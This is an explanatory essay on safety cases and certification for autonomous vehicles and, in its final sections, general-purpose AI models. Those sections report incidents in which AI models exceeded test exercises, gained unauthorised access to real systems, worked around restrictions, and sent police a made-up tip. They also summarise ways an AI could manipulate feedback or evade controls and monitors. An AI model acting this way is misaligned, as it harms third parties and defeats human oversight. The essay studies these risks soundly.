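Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American safety organisation, published UL 4600 in April 2020. Koopman helped lead its development. The standard covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It is 281 pages long but does not prescribe a technology or a test. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard also sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk.

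UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* helps developers mostly through long lists of "prompt elements", topics they should consider. For example, a prompt about pedestrians who ignore traffic rules would have been useful to Uber's engineers before the Tempe crash. The standard describes its lists as non-exhaustive and its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case.

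UL 4600 defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk "as defined by the safety case", so the developer decides what safety means and then argues that the vehicle achieves it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out this freedom. It is hard to avoid when no regulator has set a target, but a company could choose a lenient one.

Both the developer and an independent assessor check conformity with UL 4600, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The public usually sees less. The self-driving company Aurora has published the structure of its safety argument but not the evidence for its claims, according to *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), so outsiders cannot check them.

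### Confirmation bias and the loss of Nimrod XV230

Leveson studied safety cases after advising the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were recommending them. She argued against adopting them in the United States in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), and summarised her objections in a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. Her first objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. She says that engineers whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to overlook reasons why it isn't, and that reviewers tend to do the same.

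The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft from the 1960s. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and later described the accident in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). Decades of modifications had left pipes at about 400 degrees where leaking fuel could reach them. The crew could not get to that part of the aircraft, and it had no automatic fire suppression. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm.

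The Ministry of Defence paid the Nimrod's manufacturers several hundred thousand pounds to write a safety case for the aircraft, and officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. None of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write it, and few knew that it existed. The safety case left 40% of the risks open or without proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed XV230. Reading the list of open risks should have been enough for a reviewer to find the problem.

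Haddon-Cave thought that military safety cases in general had become "self-fulfilling prophesies", whose writers argued that an aircraft was safe without examining what might make it unsafe. Leveson's objection is very similar. But Haddon-Cave also called safety cases "invaluable", and his inquiry concluded that a careful one would have prevented the loss. He wanted the armed forces to write shorter ones themselves, with help from crews and mechanics, and to call them "risk cases".

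Peter Wilkinson, who worked on offshore safety cases at HSE after Piper Alpha, reviewed Leveson's paper and objected that she relied too heavily on the Nimrod aircraft, which he considered a seriously flawed example. But Haddon-Cave points out that Cullen had heard of similar problems with safety cases at an earlier inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Witnesses there said that outside consultants wrote safety cases that staff did not find useful, and that auditors followed paper trails without checking what happened in practice.

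### Searching for reasons to doubt the argument

Habli and colleagues accept confirmation bias as a credible criticism of safety cases. They reject the idea that developers write safety cases only at the end of development, since researchers have long urged them to start with the design. But Richard Hawkins, one of Habli's two co-authors, later listed after-the-fact assurance among the weaknesses of current practice.

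Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, proposes that developers stop after each level of the argument and ask how it could be wrong. His example is an insulin pump. The first draft of its safety case covers low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The developers then ask whether the list of hazards is complete, and find a report that some patients had allergic reactions to the materials in earlier pumps. They add that hazard, explain why they trust their search for others, and plan a way for users to report new ones. Independent reviewers later look for anything the developers missed.

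The method addresses Leveson's complaint, though Hawkins has illustrated it only with this simple example and says wider validation is still to come. In the example, the missing hazard was known from reports of experience with earlier pumps. Developers of a new kind of system may have no such reports.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, an essential part of the case is a search for "defeaters", which are reasons the argument could be wrong. Developers must record each one and either show that it does not hold or change the system or the argument to address it. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest asking a separate team to write a "countercase" arguing that the system is unsafe, for which one serious defeater would be enough.

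They also want developers to ask whether they would have seen the same evidence if the claim were false. One way to measure this is:

strength of evidence = [P(evidence if claim true) − P(evidence if claim false)] / [P(evidence if claim true) + P(evidence if claim false)]

A result near 1 means strong evidence, and a result near 0 means that the evidence hardly helps. Suppose that the taxi's sensor passes a series of tests with adult dummies. A good sensor would pass with probability 0.95, but a bad one that misses children and single limbs would still pass with probability 0.90:

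(0.95 − 0.90) / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.03

If the testers add child-sized dummies and single limbs, the bad sensor might pass with a probability of only 0.10:

(0.95 − 0.10) / (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 0.81

Passing the first series shows almost nothing about the defect that matters. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend quantifying these judgments, because rough estimates such as "low" and "high" are enough to identify a weak test.

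It is unclear how often developers search this hard. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports a search of publications from 2004 to 2024 that found only six safety arguments with recorded defeaters, drawn from ten papers and including some written by the researchers' own team. Companies may keep better records in private. But developers who want approval have a reason to choose defeaters they can answer, and even sincere developers may dismiss a real danger, as some Cruise staff did when they called the pedestrian accident "unrealistic". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to general-purpose AI models, concedes that building a safety case is "an example of motivated reasoning". Defeaters therefore reduce bias, but an outsider still needs to check the case.

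### Who can check it?

Leveson doubts that regulators can evaluate safety cases if applicants may use any kind of argument. The regulator would need people who can judge every kind, and she does not know many who could, "including myself". She recalls a European regulator who accepted probabilistic risk assessments because the systems in his industry had become too complex for his staff to understand in detail. When she asked how they could know whether the probabilities were reasonable, he had no answer.

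Leveson's staffing figures come from the offshore oil industry. Britain had about as many inspectors as rigs. Norway had about 100 people on compliance and audit work, all with postgraduate or equivalent training, for 105 installations. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. She concludes that American safety cases would get little real scrutiny, and that prescriptive regulation needs fewer staff.

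Installations vary in size, so the ratios are only a rough guide, and having few inspectors may mean weak oversight under any kind of rule. But the gap is large enough to support Leveson's practical worry, and Wilkinson's reply strengthens it. He says that British and Australian regulators counter bias by challenging each safety case rigorously, and that they have generally had higher status and pay than American regulators. He criticises Leveson for neglecting the need for an effective regulator, but her point is that the United States would not pay for one.

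Leveson and Wilkinson also disagree about companies' motives. Leveson says that some American companies promote safety cases in the hope of escaping strict procedural standards. Wilkinson replies that compliance in the North Sea was neither cheap nor easy, and that Cullen's inquiry prompted the change. These accounts are compatible, because a safety case that is demanding when a strong regulator reads it can be easy to produce when nobody does.

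### Have safety cases reduced accidents?

Leveson claimed in a 2011 paper that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson found no source for this and said published North Sea data did not support it. The data he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the new safety case rules took effect, so they cannot show whether accidents fell when the rules changed.

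Leveson warned in January 2014 that linking countries' accident rates to their ways of regulating was "dicey at best". Three days later, she argued that the industries with the best accident statistics, such as civil aviation, use prescriptive regulation rather than safety cases. Her warning applies to this comparison too, because aviation's record has many other causes. Aviation regulation is also not wholly prescriptive, since its probability targets are goal-based. Wilkinson objects similarly to her other example, the US Navy's nuclear submarines, because one organisation runs a few classes of similar boats, while many companies run North Sea installations that differ widely in design.

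The evidence for safety cases is also weak. Wilkinson cites a 2003 literature review by the consultants Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. But the review covered perceived benefits and did not show that accidents had fallen. Habli and colleagues call reports of successful projects "little more than detailed anecdotes". They add that most safety methods lack good evidence, which is also true of STPA.

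In the 2014 discussion, Andrew Rae, then at the University of York, suggested smaller experiments, such as testing whether an explicit argument helps reviewers find weaknesses or makes them miss more. Researchers could run these without waiting for accidents.

### What if there is no precedent?

Leveson's 2014 post recommends "prescriptive regulation based on historical precedent". This would have suited the Nimrod, because engineers have long known that fuel can ignite on a hot pipe. A rule could require them to keep the two apart or install fire suppression, and an inspector could check the result without reading an argument.

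New kinds of system pose a problem for this approach. After the Cruise accident, a regulator could have written a rule about driverless cars moving with somebody underneath, but by then a woman had been injured. Wilkinson says that offshore rulemaking could not keep up with changing technology either. It is also unclear which design features a rule should require of a neural network.

Leveson has a partial answer, because she counts rules about method as "prescriptive". She puts MIL-STD-882, the US military's safety standard, in this category because developers must follow set procedures and cannot choose their own type of argument. A regulator could likewise require STPA for a system that has no precedent. The regulator's staff would then have to master one method, and every applicant would have to consider when "pull over" is a dangerous command.

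Les Chambers, an engineer who had written a safety case for an underground railway in Asia, argued on the mailing list that every form of regulation is open to confirmation bias, because developers always choose what evidence to present. Leveson answered that people who must follow a specific process do not get to choose. The 737 MAX supports Chambers's argument, since Boeing carried out the required hazard assessment and still underrated the danger of MCAS. STPA analysts would also have to choose, for example, which contexts to consider.

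A required analysis also leaves part of the approval decision open. STPA can produce the constraint that a taxi must not move with anyone under it, but it does not show that the sensor works or determine how many false alarms are tolerable. Tracy White, who worked in a regulatory environment that used safety cases, wrote in the same discussion that people who are used to prescriptive rules tend to argue that a system is safe "because we did x,y,z", without explaining why those steps are enough for their project. A standards committee has already considered that question for familiar systems, but the developer of a new system has to answer it, and the answer is essentially a safety case.

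Regulators can therefore use both. *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments* (Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) represents the steps of STPA as claims and evidence in Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety arguments. For the taxi, the table of unsafe commands would support the claim that the company had searched for hazards systematically, and each constraint would become a claim that needs its own evidence. Such mixtures are already in use. Cullen recommended both prescriptive and goal-based rules for offshore oil, and Chambers wrote his railway safety case because a prescriptive standard required one.

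This combination seems better than a free choice of argument, since it limits what applicants can leave out and gives reviewers a fixed place to start. It still requires skilled reviewers, and it cannot supply missing evidence about a learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby have seen conventional safety cases "floundering" when developers apply them to autonomous systems driven by machine learning. A company with no evidence that its pedestrian detector works in fog can say so in the safety case, but it then has to get that evidence or keep its taxis off the road in fog.

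## Can approval be limited at first and revised in service?

Regulators can reduce what engineers need to know before a system enters service by initially approving less than the developer eventually wants. They can limit the system's behaviour, so that a simple, trusted mechanism takes over before the learned component does harm. They can also limit where and how people use the system, then relax those limits as evidence comes in. For example, a taxi company that keeps its cars off the road in fog does not need evidence that they can drive safely in fog.

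### Stopping in time

Run-time assurance means monitoring a system in operation and switching to a simpler, trusted controller when the system nears a safety limit. In a car, engineers might set a safety boundary based on the speed and the distance to the nearest object ahead, both measured by a monitor. When the car reaches the boundary, a switch disconnects the learned component and a backup controller applies the brakes.

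The boundary has to leave enough room for the backup to work. If a car travels at speed *v*, takes time *T* to start braking and then slows at a steady rate *a*, it stops in a distance of:

*vT* + *v*² / 2*a*

At 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), with a half-second delay and braking of 6 metres per second squared, that is:

15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 6) ≈ 26 metres

If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel another 1.5 metres between checks, so the switch should operate at about 28 metres. At twice the speed, it should operate at about 93 metres.

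Engineers need to know the road conditions for this calculation, but not what the network would have done next or whether the object is a person or a skip. If a wet surface halves the braking rate, the car needs 45 metres to stop, and with a backup set for dry roads it would hit the object at more than 20 mph. Engineers could assume that the road is always wet, but the backup would then brake in many situations that the car could have handled. The formula also assumes that the object stays still, but a pedestrian who steps out ten metres ahead is inside the boundary before the monitor can react.

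### Trusting the simple parts

Bloomfield and Rushby make the most detailed case for building AI systems with conventionally engineered "guards" that check the AI component's behaviour and override it when necessary. Engineers can try to keep faults out of a system, make it tolerate faults, or help it recover after a failure. Keeping faults out requires understanding the design, and nobody understands a large neural network well enough to do that. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore rely mainly on tolerating faults, which is the purpose of the guards. They welcome efforts to make the network itself trustworthy through careful training and testing, but do not consider them strong enough for the highest levels of confidence.

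One example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a specified block of airspace. Ordinary navigation and guidance systems can check its position and turn it back at the edge. An industry guideline for unmanned aircraft already endorses this arrangement. These two systems have written requirements and known designs, so certifiers can analyze them with fault trees, trace their code to the requirements and run coverage tests. Certifiers need much less evidence about the network, and if the developer retrains it, most of the evidence about the other two systems still applies.

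Developers can sometimes make a guard possible by changing what the system has to do. An autonomous shuttle bus needs sophisticated perception if it shares the road with cars and pedestrians, but not if it runs on its own fenced track.

However, developers can't just add a guard to a finished system. The main software may correctly classify a manoeuvre as safe, but the guard may still brake because the manoeuvre brings the car close to the guard's boundary. The main software then has to choose a worse manoeuvre to avoid triggering the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers have to design the layers together, as Leveson would also want.

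### Monitors that share the AI's perception

On a city street, the guard needs the positions of other road users. If it gets them from the same learned perception software as the main system, it won't stop the car from hitting a pedestrian the software has missed. Bloomfield and Rushby find this weakness in several published safety layers, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for avoiding dangerous situations on the road. The rules may be sound, but they protect only the people the software has detected. Engineers can't multiply the failure probabilities of the main system and the guard, because one missed object defeats both.

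The guard could instead have its own simple sensors, like the automatic emergency braking in many ordinary cars. This removes the shared weakness but doesn't cover every kind of crash. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which involve running into something ahead. The American Automobile Association found in tests that existing emergency braking systems helped somewhat with rear-end collisions and not at all with sideways collisions at intersections. A simple guard also brakes for harmless objects, which is dangerous in traffic.

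Engineers therefore face a trade-off between crude guards they can assure and more capable ones they can't. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using both, as nuclear plants do. A plant has a control system for normal running, a limitation system that nudges it back towards safe conditions, and a shutdown system that engineers assure to the highest level. In a car, the middle layer could be a second AI system with its own perception, which treats everything it detects as an unidentified object to avoid. If the main system classified something ahead as a cardboard box and prepared to drive over it, the emergency backup would brake hard at the last moment, but the middle layer could change lanes well before that.

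The middle layer only has to make emergency braking rare, so moderate confidence in it is enough. The safety claim still depends on the backup, which must detect every hazard and respond safely to it. Such a backup seems achievable for an aircraft in a block of airspace. Nobody has shown how to build one for a taxi among pedestrians, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not claim that anyone has.

### Approving a use in a context

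In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) assume that nobody can fully specify an open environment in advance. They propose that certifiers approve specific uses in specific contexts and keep revising the list. For example, certifiers might let a drone deliver parcels in suburbs but not yet among tower blocks.

The developer begins with a partial description of the system's parts, the contexts where it should work, what counts as success in each, and the variations it must cope with. Any of these can change during three stages of testing. Early-phase testing is done in a laboratory or on a computer model. In transitional testing, the developer tries hard cases in realistic but tightly controlled surroundings to find out where the system stops working. Confirmatory testing is supervised use within the approved pairs. It also helps reveal systems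 that work as designed but don't do what their users wanted. The developer can go back a stage whenever the evidence contradicts the model.

In one worked example, a drone must land on the spot if it loses its radio connection, possibly on top of a delivery robot. The model represents the streets as a grid. At each step the drone loses its connection with probability *p*₁, and once it has landed it regains the connection with probability *p*₂. A designer with little data might assume that *p*₁ and *p*₂ are equal. The drone's chance of delivering its parcel without hitting the robot is then at least about 93% in the model. If later tests show that the probabilities differ, the designer uses the model to recalculate that chance.

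The designer can use the results to set a condition for approval, such as a *p*₁ of no more than 0.15. The suburb might meet this condition while the city does not, because concrete buildings block the signal. The designer could then fit a better radio, ask for more signal towers, or have the drone land only on rooftops. Rooftop landings prevent the collision whatever the two probabilities are, but the drone might run low on battery while waiting for the robot to move. The designer would then add the battery to the model.

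This condition is far easier to test than a collision rate. If each step is independent, the number of steps without a lost connection needed to show with 95% confidence that *p*₁ is below 0.15 is:

ln(0.05) / ln(0.85) ≈ 18.4

So 19 steps would be enough. The saving comes from the model, which links lost connections to collisions, and it disappears if drones also hit robots for a reason the model omits. Bakirtzis and colleagues argue that a system that behaves unsafely in a simple grid is unlikely to be safe in the real world. That is reasonable, but a system that behaves safely in the grid may still be dangerous on the street. They leave open how much evidence should be enough to widen an approval, which a regulator would most need to know.

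*Rethinking Safety Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Levy, 2026) describes a larger research programme on dynamic certification. The six-university project is led by the University of Texas at Austin, where Ufuk Topcu, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, is a professor. The researchers want to record what designers, operators and users expect and how those expectations change, verify systems while they learn, and work out how quickly safety guarantees weaken outside tested conditions. The last aim bears most directly on when to widen an approval. They plan to explore their ideas in shipboard firefighting and underwater mine clearance. Levy describes aims but no results, so dynamic certification remains a proposal.

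### Who takes the early risk?

Both groups of researchers compare their approach with clinical trials. A drug company usually tests a new drug on fewer than a hundred people, then on several hundred patients, then on up to a few thousand, and continues to watch for side effects after approval. Bakirtzis and colleagues call this an "existence proof" that staged certification can work, though they accept that regulators could not simply copy the procedures.

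The comparison with drug trials has two weaknesses. First, a drug is the same molecule in every phase, but developers keep updating software, so some of the evidence from an early phase concerns a version that has since been replaced. Second, the people at risk are in a different position. Trial volunteers give informed consent, doctors monitor them, and patients may benefit from the treatment. A taxi passenger chooses to get in, but the woman whom Uber's test car killed in Tempe had not agreed to take part in a test. People in the first few launch cities also take risks that mostly benefit people who get the service later. The Texas project's shipboard examples partly avoid this problem, because crews have accepted dangerous work and trained for it.

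Bloomfield and Rushby defend the staged argument already made for new aircraft types, in which each failure-free period supports a larger fleet in the next. If assessors have strong grounds to think a system is free of faults, a cautious method lets them expect about ten times as many failure-free hours as testers have already observed. So 10,000 hours of successful testing could support a small fleet's first 100,000 hours. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that early users face more risk than later ones, but consider this ethical because the risk is tolerable at every stage.

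Koopman has criticised versions of this argument that rest only on tests and accumulated miles. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts it when assessors have good reason for confidence before the first stage. Assessors lack that confidence in a learned driver, but a conventional guard could provide some of it because they can examine the guard's design. Phased approval therefore seems much more defensible when run-time assurance protects the public during the early phases than when the first phase is essentially an experiment on passers-by.

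### Three current schemes

Regulators have already adopted parts of these ideas for medical devices and automated vehicles:

| | US medical devices | UN rules on automated driving | Britain's Automated Vehicles Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved at the start | The device, a list of planned changes, and the tests each change must pass | The vehicle type, based on the maker's safety management, a safety case and tests | The vehicle, where and when it may drive itself, and the company responsible for it |
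| Monitored | Performance measures in the plan, deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Critical events, other significant events and longer-term trends | Incidents, traffic offences, and general performance against national safety principles |
| Leads to new review or suspension | A significant change outside the plan, or a serious safety problem | A significant change to the approved type, or vehicles that no longer conform | A vehicle that no longer drives safely and legally, or a company that breaks its conditions |

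The medical scheme is the most cautious. In 2022 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. For example, the plan for a network that detects strokes on brain scans might allow the maker to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version without another application, provided that the new version detects at least as many strokes as the old one on a protected test set and raises no more false alarms. If the maker wants the network to detect tumours as well, it has to apply again, because that is a new use.

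The FDA thus approves a range of future versions without seeing any of them. This deals with the problem that retraining can change any weight in a network, while still requiring approval in advance. However, the maker has to predict its changes and know how to test them. This is realistic for a stroke detector, where doctors can establish the right answer for each scan. It would be harder for a driverless taxi, whose developer often changes the software in response to situations nobody predicted.

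The UN rules give the manufacturer more freedom. They cover fully driverless vehicles and systems that let the driver stop watching the road in some situations. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) say the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, and Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that they set no single performance threshold.

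UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) announced in June that a UN forum had adopted the rules, but the binding version, draft Regulation No. 185, is not yet law. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will then take effect unless more than a fifth of them object. A parallel global technical regulation is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each of these countries considers adopting all or part of it and must give a reason if it can't.

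Consumer Reports (2026), the product-testing organisation, supports the draft's requirements for reporting after deployment, and told NHTSA that any American framework based on the draft should strengthen the agency's own crash-reporting order. It wants the agency to specify how to measure equivalence to a careful human driver. It also wants companies to report how far their vehicles have driven, since crash counts mean little without mileage. Its strongest objection is that in the United States a safety case could become a manufacturer's statement that nobody reviews, because NHTSA mostly steps in after vehicles are on the road. Leveson has a similar worry about American regulators.

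Officials are still working out what should happen after approval. In papers from October 2026 listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain asked when a feature should be switched off after a car has had to stop itself, and raised questions about requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment. Japan asked how the rules should treat systems in which one AI model does everything from perception to steering. If such a system crashes, investigators may be unable to find out why, and so may not know which part of its approval to reconsider. The Netherlands proposed regulating AI through the manufacturer's own processes for data, testing and change control, partly to avoid re-approving each update to a model. This resembles the FDA's approach, but an FDA plan lists the changes and the pass marks beforehand. Without something similar, the regulator would be approving the manufacturer's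 processes more than its cars.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives regulators the broadest powers over vehicles already in use. Ministers authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if it can do so safely and legally, and each authorisation names a company that answers for how the vehicle drives. Officials can fine that company, order it to correct a problem, or change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. They must also monitor how authorised vehicles perform overall and report on it every year. Specialist inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame.

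Regulators need honest information to use these powers, and the companies hold most of it. The Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information from regulators or to give them false information, which would have been relevant to Cruise's vague account of the dragging in San Francisco. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to put the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026. On that timetable, nobody will know for some time how readily ministers will suspend a popular service.

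### Change and early warning

Leveson says that almost all accidents happen after some kind of change. Planned changes, such as software updates, are easier to manage because engineers can assess their effects beforehand. The FDA's plans deal with this kind of change. To assess a change, engineers need a record of why earlier engineers chose the design and what they assumed, with links from each hazard to the parts of the code that deal with it. With a learned component, engineers can't link hazards to particular parts of the code, but the company can still record its assumptions.

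Unplanned changes are more difficult. Equipment wears, people treat a system differently as they get used to it, and cities introduce new kinds of scooter. Leveson says that systems often drift towards higher risk during use. She therefore wants leading indicators, which give warning, before anyone gets hurt, that an important assumption no longer holds. If the safety case for a taxi assumes that a sensor underneath can detect a person's foot, staff could slide a dummy foot under each car every morning. A rise in misses would be a reason to take cars out of service.

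An indicator could also have tested Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond quickly to MCAS, since the Lion Air crew who flew the day before the crash took far longer than Boeing had assumed. But a report would have had only a day to reach Boeing before the crash, and somebody would have needed to know beforehand that the response time mattered.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar tool, the safety performance indicator, which tests a lesser claim in the safety case. For example, a car might be expected to stay at least a metre from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case probably needs correcting. UL 4600 already has extensive requirements for such indicators.

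The European Commission has tested some candidates on recorded driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The best was the distance to the vehicle ahead, which would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is encouraging, but the recordings were of human drivers, and automated cars may crash in other ways. The test also doesn't show that a fleet which follows more closely this month will have more crashes next month.

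Companies also have to watch for more than the most common complaint. Most complaints at Cruise were about blocked lanes, so a response based only on the number of complaints would have made the cars more likely to pull over.

An indicator of this kind can test only an assumption that somebody has written down. For perception, Bloomfield and Rushby favour software that constantly predicts what its sensors will detect next and measures how wrong it was. A rise in these errors might warn of a problem even if nobody had listed its cause. Uber's software repeatedly changed its classification of the woman in Tempe in under five seconds. Counting such changes on earlier drives might have alerted engineers to a problem even if nobody had thought of people crossing outside a crosswalk.

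## Can general-purpose AI models be certified?

The FDA can approve a stroke detector and Britain can authorise a driverless taxi because each has a stated use. A general-purpose AI model has no stated use, and people can apply it to many tasks, including ones its developer did not plan for. The best-known examples are large language models such as Anthropic's Claude, which answer questions and write software. When a company connects them to tools such as a web browser, they can also carry out long tasks as "agents".

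### What a driverless car has and a language model lacks

A driverless taxi company can define an operational design domain, such as certain streets in clear weather, and keep its cars off the road in fog. A language model accepts any text, and nobody has a list of conditions that separates familiar requests from unfamiliar ones.

A general-purpose model's failure rate depends on what people ask it to do, whereas a self-driving taxi has one job, so testers can count its crashes per mile. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which the British government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models were off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected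 real people and organisations.

That figure tells a certifier little about other uses. Suppose that a model oversteps once in a million ordinary tasks but in 21% of tasks like these, and that one task in 10,000 is of this kind:

0.9999 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.21 ≈ 0.000022

About 95% of the incidents would then come from 0.01% of the use. A certifier who didn't know how common the unusual tasks were could be wrong about the overall incident rate by a factor of ten or more, even with perfect measurements of the rate for each kind of task.

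People disagree more about which losses to list for a general-purpose AI model than for a car. The list might include leaked secrets, bad medical advice or a cyberattack. Some researchers count losing control of an AI system as a loss in itself, while most treat it as a hazard that may lead to one.

The control structure is unsettled too. The developer trains the model, another company may write its standing instructions, and a user gives it tasks. Any of them can connect it to new tools, and it may then affect people who have never heard of it.

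All four gaps were present in a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted forms they should not have, bypassed access restrictions and exploited a basic software flaw, all on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

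In one test, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it sent the police a made-up tip. The police website marked the tip as spam, and the police learned about it only when Anthropic told them more than eleven weeks later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

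Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the testers had banned purchases, logins, new accounts, destructive submissions and the entry of personal data, but had not ruled out sending forms. Uber's requirements had a similar gap for people who cross outside a crosswalk. A ban on sending any form would have prevented the false tip. Such a ban would do little harm in a test like this one, but it would stop the model from booking a train.

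### Should certifiers approve the model or the deployment?

The right rule about forms depends on the job, which is a reason to certify each deployment separately. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge letters, which a doctor checks and signs. The task is fixed, the possible losses are fairly clear (a patient might take the wrong dose, for example), and the hospital can keep the model off the internet. A certifier could measure how often the drafts contain dangerous errors and how often doctors catch them.

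The best argument for this approach is that safety is a property of the whole system, which is also why the FAA never certifies a fuel computer alone. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies Leveson's ideas to AI and concludes that a model that performs well is neither sufficient nor always necessary for safety. The hospital might be safe with a mediocre model if doctors caught its mistakes, but if they stopped reading the drafts, even an excellent model might not keep it safe. Dobbe wants developers to assume the AI will fail and to show they know how to prevent harm when it does.

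There is also a strong argument for certifying the model itself. A flaw in the model affects every product built on it, just as a flaw in a type design affects every aircraft of that type. A hospital using the model cannot inspect its training or correct its weights. If the model were not certified, thousands of customers would each have to repeat tests that the developer could do once, with better access.

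Some harm also happens before a model is deployed. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 and an internal research model gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-deployment cybersecurity tests. A certifier who examined only customers' products would have missed these incidents.

The FAA certifies an aircraft engine with stated operating limits, and the aircraft maker then has to show that the engine is safe in a particular aircraft. A similar division seems most sensible for AI. The developer would support a few narrow claims about the model, such as that it stops when it is refused permission, and each company with a high-stakes use would show that its use is safe. But the developer's claims would have to hold across a far wider range of conditions than any engine meets.

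### How people could lose control

Leveson's accident model, STAMP, does not need a complete description of what a model will do, so it might suit general-purpose AI better than failure-based analysis. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use it to sort the ways that people could lose control of a system containing AI. In their account, people have lost control when the system no longer stays within its safety constraints, and the cause can lie anywhere in the control loop:

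- The constraints may be missing because regulation lags behind the technology, or a company may relax them after a quiet period that was only luck.
- The people in charge may have a wrong process model. They may underestimate what the AI can do, or believe that it learned the goal they intended when it learned a slightly different one.
- Feedback may be late or incomplete, or the AI may manipulate it.
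- Commands may fail because the AI acts faster than people can respond, or because it complies only when a command does not interfere with its own goals.
- Managers may see that they ought to switch the system off but be unwilling to, because the business depends on it.

Several of these causes do not require a hostile or especially capable AI, and some of them were present in the 737 MAX accidents.

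Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They considered only the simplest arrangement, a person supervising a system in operation, and left out both groups of AI agents and models that change their own training. They produced a well-organised list of causes to check, but did not estimate which are likely. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that STPA can identify causes of harm that unstructured methods may miss.

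### When the controlled process can get round its controls

STPA analysts look for enforceable constraints and trustworthy feedback. Unlike a valve, an AI model may try to get around its constraints. Anthropic classed most of the behaviours in its October report as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and, as Fortune quotes the company, "works around a restriction instead of stopping". For such a model, an analyst has to ask whether each constraint would hold if the model tried to get past it, which engineers normally ask only about human intruders.

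Feedback was poor in the July incidents as well. The testers told Claude, and believed, that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the connection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. In August it discovered a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts it had missed.

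Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. The search also found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works. However, Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial filter had flagged. A reviewing model can miss a problem if it shares a blind spot with the model under review, much as a car's safety monitor can fail when it relies on the main system's perception.

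Barrett and colleagues point out that STPA already deals with people, who can also deceive and break rules. A chief executive controls thousands of employees who together know far more than the executive does. This is a fair reply, though Barrett and colleagues accept that the speed and scale of AI deception may make it a different problem. Employees also differ, so one may report what another is hiding, whereas copies of a model have the same weights and may all fail in the same way.

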